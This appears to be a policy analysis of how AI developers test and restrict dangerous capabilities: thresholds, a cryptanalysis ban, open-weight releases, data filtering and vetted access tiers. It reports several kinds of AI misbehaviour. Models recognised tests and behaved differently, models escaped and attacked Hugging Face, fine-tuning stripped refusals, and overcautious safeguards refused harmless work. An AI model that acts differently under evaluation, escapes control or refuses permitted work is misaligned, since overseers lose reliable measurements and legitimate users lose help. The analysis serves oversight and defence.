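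A threshold based on time saved might have put Mythos 5.2 close to CB-2, while one based on feasibility would have put it far below. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each of these documents, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but he complains that Anthropic hasn't said what score would have changed its conclusion.

The wording of the threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams that had expert backing, and now refers to substituting for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on a plain reading, a model that greatly speeds up a competent team could meet the old description and miss the new one. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic has also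 generally moved from yes-or-no thresholds towards overall assessments of risk. These assessments can take in more evidence, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell when the company has relaxed its standard.

OpenAI uses its own levels to rate its models' hacking abilities. In September it announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level and that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest hacking abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

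### Why the tests may miss a sudden jump

Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic's method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. In the scenario he describes, each model does a little better than the last and the testers judge each small improvement to be safe, until somebody finds a way around the model's remaining weaknesses.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a weapons project succeeds only if the literature review, the computer analysis and the choice of which idea to pursue all go right. If a model's chances at these are 95, 90 and 5 percent, and they are independent, the whole project succeeds about 4 percent of the time:

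0.95 × 0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04

Perfecting the literature review would hardly change that figure, but raising the chance of a good choice from 5 to 60 percent would lift it to about 51 percent. A tester who tracked only the overall result would see almost no improvement over several models, then a sudden jump. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 as strong on literature and computation but weak on judgement, which fits this pattern worryingly well.

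Testers can look for the leap by scoring each part separately, or by having an expert supply the part that the model does badly. The specialist team's low feasibility score is somewhat reassuring, since those users presumably had good judgement of their own. But it was one exercise, and the teams also reported problems with the software around the model, which a later product update might fix.

### Code-breaking joins the list

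Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments, passwords and messages private, relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Someone who found a fast solution to one of these problems could threaten every system that depends on it. In July 2026 AI companies still treated this kind of research as ordinary science. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and to improve an attack on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

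In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the announcement, withheld their methods, and said the public faced no immediate threat. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

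Three days later Anthropic banned the use of Claude to develop new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems it relies on. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, customers can still add encryption to an app, find bugs in encryption code and replace outdated settings. The ban applies even to security professionals whom the company has vetted for other sensitive work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption*, connects the ban to the National Security Agency's 2 December warning, which urged a fast switch to newer encryption because of the same flaws.

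One likely reason to stop vetted defenders as well is the time a repair takes. A company can often fix a software bug in days, but replacing the cryptography that secures the internet takes years, and attackers could use a leaked method throughout that time.

There are serious arguments against the ban, some of them in the companies' own statement. The companies argue that cryptographic systems become trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break them, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Anthropic's block also covers attacks on the post-quantum replacements, so outside researchers can't use Claude to look for new weaknesses in the algorithms that governments want everyone to adopt. Because the methods are secret, outsiders also can't check how dangerous the capability is or whether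 the restriction is too broad.

The timing shows how quickly a list of hazards can go out of date. Anthropic's yearly revision of its rules, the *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), took effect on 12 November, and the cryptography ban followed 26 days later. On a strictly annual schedule, the ban would not have come until late 2027.

### How mistakes come to light

A test can underestimate what a model can do. This becomes clear when more skilled users, or users with better tools, get results that the testers didn't. The beginners in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI, so they probably got less out of the models than an experienced user would. Safeguards can also make a model seem less capable than it is. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), users thought in July that Claude Fable 5 had become less capable, but a classifier was passing its hardest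 tasks to an older model. Anyone testing Fable through the public service then would have been partly measuring the older model.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In 43 percent of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity indicated that it took the situation for a test and that this influenced one of its choices. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. Anthropic has said little about how much this changes the results. The audits examined conduct, not biological skill, so they don't show that any model has hidden a dangerous ability, but they are a reason to compare test scores with what happens in real use.

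A correct test result can also go out of date after release, as happened when GPT-5.3 Codex completed much longer hacking tasks when given a larger working budget. A developer that tests only at launch won't notice such a change.

Restrictions that are too broad cause complaints and worse performance on harmless work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which introduced those models in June, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and said they were triggered in under 5 percent of sessions. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of general computer work, although the two are the same model. According to paddo, the difference came from hacking safeguards reacting to tasks unrelated to hacking. Turner (2026) remarks in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2* that anyone doing real work in biology will probably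 hit a guardrail. That is one user's impression, but researchers whom a model refuses may go elsewhere without telling the developer.

Average figures can hide the effect of a restriction on legitimate users. Anthropic expects the cryptography block to affect less than 0.006 percent of Opus sessions, but warns that it may stop legitimate work in number theory and the design of new cryptography. If the people who do that work accounted for one session in 10,000, the block could stop more than half of their sessions and still affect less than 0.006 percent of all sessions. A fairer measure would be the share of legitimate requests refused within each affected profession.

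### When to test again and when to lift a restriction

A date in the calendar is a poor trigger by itself, as the cryptography case shows. The errors above suggest several others:

- the developer trains a new model, including a cheaper one that might inherit abilities from last year's best;
- a new tool or a larger working budget noticeably raises an existing model's scores;
- users outside the company do something that the tests indicated the model couldn't do;
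- another developer releases a comparable model, which changes what people can already get;
- legitimate users report many wrongful refusals.

The strongest reason to lift a restriction is that defenders have removed the weakness. Once most systems use the post-quantum standards, new attacks on the old algorithms will be far less dangerous. Anthropic's announcement includes no such condition, though the companies' own target of mid-2027 would be a natural date for a review. Banks and hospitals may take longer, and anyone who recorded encrypted traffic before the switch could still decrypt it afterwards. Lifting the ban on attacking the new standards would need a separate justification, because no later switch is planned that would make those attacks harmless.

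A restriction also loses its purpose when everyone can get the same help elsewhere. Deciding whether the help is the same requires comparing reliability and cost, as well as whether a rival model can do the task at all. If an open-weight model succeeds one time in ten, blocking a hosted model that succeeds nine times in ten still withholds a lot of help. New evidence of low uplift could also justify lifting a restriction, if it came from a trial that used current models and tools and was large enough to detect a real effect. The 2025 laboratory trial meets neither condition.

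Developers can also lift part of a restriction. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting all of the model's users search source code for vulnerabilities, even though the model had the strongest hacking abilities of any it had released. It continued to block riskier work. Programmers need these searches to fix their own software, but attackers can run them on any program whose code is public. If people misuse the searches, Anthropic can restore the block within hours, but people will still know about the flaws they have already found.

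## Deciding whether to publish a model's weights

A developer that lifts a restriction on a hosted model too early can restore the restriction. Publishing the weights permanently removes that option, so the developer has to judge the danger correctly before publishing, including what other people could make the model do after changing it.

### What a developer can't take back

Zhipu AI (Z.ai) published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late summer 2026. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), shows 410,074 downloads in one month and lists 37 compressed versions. If Zhipu found a serious hazard, it could take down the page but not delete the copies. Anyone who has a copy can share it and run it on a private system, where Zhipu cannot monitor use or ban users.

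The effects of refusal training remain in the published weights, but fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can remove them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) rewarded one of OpenAI's models for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, cites research in which well-meaning users also weakened a model's safeguards accidentally while adapting it, and standard tests often missed the change.

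Hosted models have weak safeguards too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit Far.ai tested xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found hundreds of jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request. But xAI and Google can fix those models for every user at once.

### What users gain from open weights

AISI mentions stability as a benefit of publishing weights, along with privacy, the freedom to adapt a model, and safety research that needs access to the weights. A downloaded model stays the same, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a hosted one at any time. This matters to a hospital that has approved one version, and to a scientist who wants to repeat an experiment three years later. People who run a downloaded model also pay only for computing power.

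Independence from providers helped Hugging Face in July 2026, when it was investigating the attack by OpenAI's escaped models. The safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) recounts. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an open letter, presents this as a reversal of the usual story, in which open models are the threat and closed models are the defence. This is only one incident, and a company that had arranged vetted access beforehand might not have needed the open model, though few victims of an attack will have done that.

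The economic benefits are harder to establish. CFG found few studies specific to open-weight AI and had to infer its value from research on open-source software.

### Publishing at once, after testing for the worst case

Publishing immediately is easiest to defend when a model adds little to what people can already download. OpenAI made this argument in August 2025 for gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company considers whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach OpenAI's "High" risk level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. A model reaches "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

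To answer the first question, Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build an equivalent from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

The researchers trained the biology version to search the web and to find errors they had planted in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one internal test and lower on the rest. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High". On four tests from SecureBio, the biology version averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's open-weight R1.

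The hacking version hardly improved after training on 264 practice challenges. Without hints, it failed on every simulated network. Wallace and colleagues blame general weaknesses such as poor time management, which extra hacking practice didn't fix. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either field, and the company published its weights.

This is a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests, since an attacker would remove the refusals first. It still couldn't establish the worst case. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools, and they didn't try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. Tools also keep improving after release. A developer can retest a published model later, but could no longer restrict it if the result were bad.

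The second question can miss danger that builds up over many releases. Suppose every new open-weight model scores three points higher than the best one already available. After ten releases, the best available score has risen by 30 points, yet each developer could truthfully say that its own release changed little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering a model's absolute danger. To do that, a developer would have to set a limit that applies regardless of what its competitors have published.

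### Publishing after a delay

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held the weights back for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. During that time it tested and strengthened its safeguards and gave selected security partners access. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Axios reports Zhipu's claim that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical.

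A delay lets defenders use a model before attackers can, and the developer can still cancel the release if testing goes badly. But two weeks is very short, because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone has written a fix and users have installed it. Anthropic's researchers also later used simple techniques to get past the safeguards that Zhipu spent the time on.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their strongest hacking models. A delay could be more useful if it depended on progress, for instance by lasting until the makers of major browsers and operating systems had fixed the flaws the developer's partners reported. But competitors might publish in the meantime, which is probably why Zhipu chose a set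 date.

### Training a model without hazardous material

If a model never learned something dangerous, an attacker can't recover it by removing its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter first searched every document for keywords linked to biological threats. About 92 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these keywords and passed. A small classifier could then read the rest and discard only what looked hazardous. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more keywords. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

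The researchers measured what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone and added a harder format in which a model couldn't compare the options. In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge was as good as before.

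The researchers then tried to put the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the relevant scientific text. This took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two chips. The models still showed substantial resistance to relearning the material, whereas earlier protections had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

Those protections are forms of tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make a finished model hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one of the best of these methods, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge. Circuit breaking did help when an attacker supplied the hazardous text along with the question.

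| Attack | Filtered data | Circuit breaking | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous text | Resists | Fails | Resists |
| Supplying the text with the question | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Fine-tuning and supplying the text | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Filtering can't stop a model from using what it finds through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could read the material directly, so the model would add little. That is convincing when the person needs a single fact, but less so when an AI agent can read and combine hundreds of papers.

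Ten thousand steps is also not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred could probably run many more. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good training text is the greater obstacle. The test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, which would deter most individuals but not a well-funded group. The models were also small and weak, even for 2025. A much stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from general biology, and this experiment couldn't test that.

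Two variations on the method worked poorly. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching models false information about biological threats, and the models often scored higher on tests than before. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data in addition to filtering out hazardous documents. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full sets, and found no visible difference in biology, presumably because a model can learn a fact from the half that remains.

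Developers also have to know which data to remove. Some makers of specialised biological models have left out data on viruses, but Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes a researcher who says these developers are making their best guess, because there is no expert guidance on which data is risky. If the missing data is still online, other people can fine-tune the model on it.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out of training data than biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, while much of hacking is ordinary programming skill that a model can improve through practice. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training. Zhipu says hacking ability grew faster than expected during that training, which filtering the original training text wouldn't have prevented.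 Moonshot cut the hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this doesn't seem to have achieved much either, given how the model performed in AISI's tests.

### Keeping the model hosted while a competitor publishes

A developer that hosts its model can keep fixing the safeguards and choosing who uses it. It can also combine hosting with filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without hazardous knowledge, then connecting it to a library of that knowledge for trusted users only. The usual objection is that hosting gives a few companies too much control. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* adds that the money governments and companies spend on restricting access could instead go toward making society more resilient.

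How much one developer's restraint achieves depends on the next developer. In an invented case, company A reaches a hazardous capability in January, B in June and C in September. If A holds back and B publishes, the public gets the capability five months later than it otherwise would. If B holds back too, the delay grows by three months. B's restraint achieves nothing if A has already published, and A's achieves nothing after June if B doesn't follow. The least cautious company sets the date. If five companies each have an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is only 59 percent:

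0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The measured lags are better evidence about this decision than about most other controls. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April 2026, there would have been no lag. Keeping them private therefore accounts for the whole delay of about five months before GLM-5.3 could do similar work, although Anthropic sells access to its models and had commercial reasons to keep the weights private anyway.

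Withholding weights keeps some of its benefit after a competitor publishes theirs. In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 was as good as the leading American models at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. It solved 130 of 869 exploitation tasks with a six-hour limit, while the two best American models solved 247 and 293. Attackers who relied on open weights still lacked the American models' greater ability to exploit flaws. Withholding weights also denies competitors a model to build on. GLM-5.3 shows how much an existing model can gain from further training, and anyone could have trained a published Mythos further.

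*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that progress in open models had already made restricting Mythos pointless. That was premature, because Kimi K3 was still far behind in July. But by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the newer Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Withholding the older Mythos Preview now does very little to keep the abilities covered by those tests from rogue actors.

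A developer's restraint can still matter after a rival releases a model that looks stronger. CFG complains that Anthropic applied special safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 over concerns about biological and other weapons, while DeepSeek released an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. As CFG partly concedes, those scores don't show whether R1 was as useful as Opus 4 for biological weapons. To decide whether its restraint still matters, a developer would need to compare the models on the hazardous capability itself.

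### A ban on publishing expert-level virologists

An international ban on publishing models that match an expert virologist would stop the least cautious developer from setting the date.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) bases the case for restricting such models on a test of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, which 57 virologists helped to write. OpenAI's o3 outscored about 95 percent of the experts, who answered questions from their own specialities. The article argues that these skills have until now been limited to a few hundred people from leading virology programmes, and that AI could give them to hundreds of millions. It recommends that providers of hosted models withhold the skills by default and unlock them for vetted researchers. Developers can't vet users once a model's weights are published, so the same reasoning implies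 that the weights of a model with these skills shouldn't be published.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing models able to help amateurs significantly would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. If all the deaths came from pandemics as severe as COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, the estimate would imply an extra chance of about one in 300 each year of such a pandemic. The estimate is one person's judgement and assumes that closed models have good safeguards. The essay also credits open weights with speeding up safety research, which could reduce larger risks from AI.

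A ban would need a precise threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests, which included this virology test, so a threshold based on matching experts' scores might have blocked its release. OpenAI's threshold, based on how much a model helps novices, allowed it. The 2025 laboratory trial, in which AI didn't significantly improve beginners' results, is a reason to prefer OpenAI's kind of threshold, although help to novices is much harder to measure.

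Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give defenders the same class of abilities as attackers. This argument is persuasive for hacking, where every organisation has a network to protect. It is weaker for virology, because relatively few people need expert help with dangerous viruses, and the provider of a closed model could vet them.

Another reply, which Artzi makes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, is that a variety of models may guard against uniform thinking and concentrated control. He also points out that some campaigners for open models have money at stake. Nvidia, for example, profits when many companies train models and none is big enough to design its own chips. Miller (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies urged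 American policymakers in July to avoid broad restrictions. A ban limited to virology might not be among those they oppose.

The hardest practical objection to an American ban on open weights is that Chinese developers now lead in them, so the ban would not affect the main source. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for American open-weight developers instead. The US government has been moving in a similar direction. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the government's planned voluntary reviews would exempt open models.

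Some proposals stop short of a ban. CFG wants developers to open a model only as far as they can show is safe. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) suggest a global tax on AI products that rises with their potential to help make weapons of mass destruction. The tax would give companies a reason to add safeguards or restrict access before release. It would be less suitable for the most dangerous models, because paying it would not undo the release of their weights.

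### Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has long argued that people exaggerate their dangers. In the autumn of 2026 he went further and claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached a comparable level, and that there was little public sign of damage more than a month after its weights came out. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends. He also pointed out that events could now prove predictions of disaster wrong.

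Many critical vulnerabilities in widely used software were then disclosed in what some called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his claim but admitted that he was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert. He wrote that "fine" might be the wrong word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability but not collapse.

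He kept one of his main arguments, that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, for example, the attacker would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website. This extra step makes attacks harder, but criminals routinely trick people into visiting such sites.

The October disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because defenders also find more flaws when they search harder, and Lambert's account doesn't show that attackers used GLM-5.3 to find these. A bigger weakness in his original argument is that defenders with access to closed models had months to find and repair flaws before GLM-5.3's weights came out. If Mythos had been public in April, attackers would have had it from the first day. So the quiet month after GLM-5.3's release may be partly a result of the restriction Lambert considered unnecessary.

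## Choosing who may use a hosted model

Keeping Mythos Preview's weights private gave defenders a head start only because Anthropic also chose who could use the hosted model. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan, Kara and colleagues, 2026) lists access control among five safeguard practices in current use. Access control matters especially for hacking, where a request often doesn't show whether the work is legitimate. A consultant testing a bank's network with the bank's permission needs the same help as a thief attacking it. To tell them apart, a developer has to know who is asking and who authorised the work.

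### From application to removal

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains how security professionals can get looser hacking safeguards on Claude models, under rules from October 2026. A hypothetical applicant is a small company that banks pay to try to break into their networks.

The company first has to show that it is real. It gives Anthropic its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The company also describes its work and how it will use Claude. Since that work is mainly offensive, it applies for Red Team Access, the middle of three tiers. It can qualify with a recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a software flaw. Without proof of that kind, it needs all of the following:

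- a business registration at least a year old;
- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security;
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public register, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Some of the accepted kinds of evidence will need revising. For example, a credit for finding a flaw is weaker evidence of a company's expertise now that anyone can download a model that finds flaws.

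Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed it down. An approved company can give access to up to 75 people, all from the team named in its application. The company must attest that it runs background checks on these people and controls the devices they use. It needs separate approval to work for clients, and even then its own staff must operate the model. Clients may see only finished results that those staff have reviewed. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

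Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it normally retains members' data to look for misuse. It does not publish a date by which members must show again that they qualify. A yearly renewal would catch unreported changes, such as a new owner or the departure of the two certified testers.

### From 50 organisations to individual applicants

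Anthropic reached this system through a staged release, giving the new model first to a few vetted users and later to others. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) records the first stage, on 7 April, when the company gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

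On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

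In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 to the public a week later. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that approved users get Mythos 5, the same model with looser limits. When a member of the public asks Fable about certain high-risk topics in hacking or biology, an older model answers instead. Anthropic partly made up for imprecise safeguards by deliberately making them overcautious at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

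Selling one model in two forms lets the public use most of its abilities without a background check. But anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards reaches some of what Anthropic reserves for vetted users, so vetting Mythos users protects people only as far as Fable's safeguards hold. This problem came up within days, when a reported jailbreak in Fable 5 led the US government to put export controls on both models (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic replied that the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months.

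In October Anthropic opened its lowest tier, Defense Access, to individuals. All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, so an independent bug hunter with a paid subscription and a passport can now apply for a version of it. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Keeping Mythos 5 from a small hospital's security team would mostly hurt the hospital, because attackers can now download a comparable model.

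Anthropic moved the existing Glasswing members as a group to the top tier, Specialized Access. New applicants for that tier have to show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access, so having been invited early still seems to be an advantage.

Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. Approval for security work doesn't loosen the biological safeguards, which limits the harm one mistaken approval can do.

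### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two main tiers, Blue and Red.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses | Published limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | No default cap on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | 75 users |
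| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | 25 users; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Much the same as Defense Access | Standard safeguards stay on for the newest models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised tests, vulnerability research | One specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval |

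Anthropic's tiers include new models as they come out, while OpenAI links approval to particular models. A Blue member gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, for example, but needs Red approval for the same treatment from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's method is safer when a new model is much better at hacking than the last, because the company has to decide again who should have it, but defenders may wait longer for the best tools.

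OpenAI also keeps the looser safeguards off until an administrator enables them, and each user of its coding app must then switch them on. It publishes less than Anthropic about the evidence it wants from applicants. It considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and warns that buying its services doesn't guarantee approval. In its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that these measures won't prevent all misuse.

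### False identities, resale and stolen logins

An attacker can apply under a false identity. A live selfie makes a stolen passport harder to use, but it can't expose a criminal who uses his own passport and a company he registered a year ago. The first signs of fraud may be a certificate in somebody else's name or a client reference that nobody can confirm. Later, the work may not match the stated purpose, as when a firm that tests banks in Ohio starts examining water plants abroad. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Honest firms need that chance to correct mistakes, but it also lets a fraudster improve a false application.

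Resale is harder to detect when a customer applies, because the original customer is genuine. Later signs include more users than the approved team has members, or a single account doing unrelated jobs for several organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid members to pass on access, but a company that checks only the organisation will struggle to enforce this rule. The analyst Litan made this criticism of OpenAI's early identity checks in IT Brew (2025). OpenAI now lets administrators limit Daybreak to named employees, and Anthropic counts the users in its two higher tiers, but neither measure stops an approved employee from submitting questions for an outsider.

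Attackers can also steal the login of a user the developer has already vetted. The usual warning sign is a login from an unfamiliar device or country. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of its trusted cyber access program to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, which a thief can't obtain by tricking someone into typing a password. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members who don't comply go back to ordinary access.

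Anthropic has required Defense Access members to replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, at least every seven days. Someone who steals a key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average, which is long enough for an automated attack. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys in this tier.

Adding members makes a leak more likely even if every member is careful. Suppose each organisation has an independent 1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak is about 39 percent with 50 members and 87 percent with 200:

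1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Anthropic has written that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. With that many users, leaks are practically certain, so the developer has to find them quickly and limit what each one exposes.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

The first known leak came through a contractor. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission. The group communicated through a private channel on the chat service Discord and gained access on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. One member was a contractor to Anthropic or worked for one; the accounts describe him only as a third-party contractor. Fortune (2026) adds that the group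 guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's past practices. It knew about those practices from an earlier leak at Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models.

Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access, but had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model* quotes Anthropic's statement of 22 April that it had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors or of any effect on its own systems. The account of how the group got in, and the claim that its intentions were peaceful, come from Bloomberg's reporting.

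None of these accounts suggests that the group took the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. But if Bloomberg was right, outsiders used one of the world's most closely restricted models for about two weeks. Anthropic's wording suggests that it learned of this from the report rather than from its own monitoring.

Choosing Glasswing's members more carefully would not have prevented this, because the group didn't need to join. A secret web address also gives little protection, since people can guess it or pass it on. The contractor should have had a personal login that reached only the systems his work required. Activity unrelated to that work would then have stood out. Anthropic now requires much the same of customers with Red Team Access, and it would need to hold its own contractors to those rules too.

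### Microsoft's proposal and the example of banks

So far each developer has decided for itself how closely to check its customers. On 8 December 2026 Microsoft proposed making such checks a legal duty in the United States, for cloud companies as well as AI developers. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for know-your-customer checks on anyone who obtains computing power on the scale of frontier training, or extra access to high-risk capabilities. Providers would have to identify the customer and whoever ultimately controls the access, then watch for signs of compromise, evasion or serious misuse.

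The checks would depend on the risk. A student renting one chip might need only a payment card, while a new company asking for thousands of chips would have to identify its owners. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* notes that the proposal follows the rules against money laundering and extends to intermediaries. A reseller would therefore have to know its own customers, whom a check on the first buyer would miss.

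Banks already verify customers, look for the real owner behind a company, examine risky customers more closely and report suspicious payments. Criminals still launder money through companies with respectable paperwork, so AI providers should expect some deceptive customers to pass their checks too. An AI provider also can't take back an answer it has given, whereas a bank can sometimes freeze a payment after discovering fraud.

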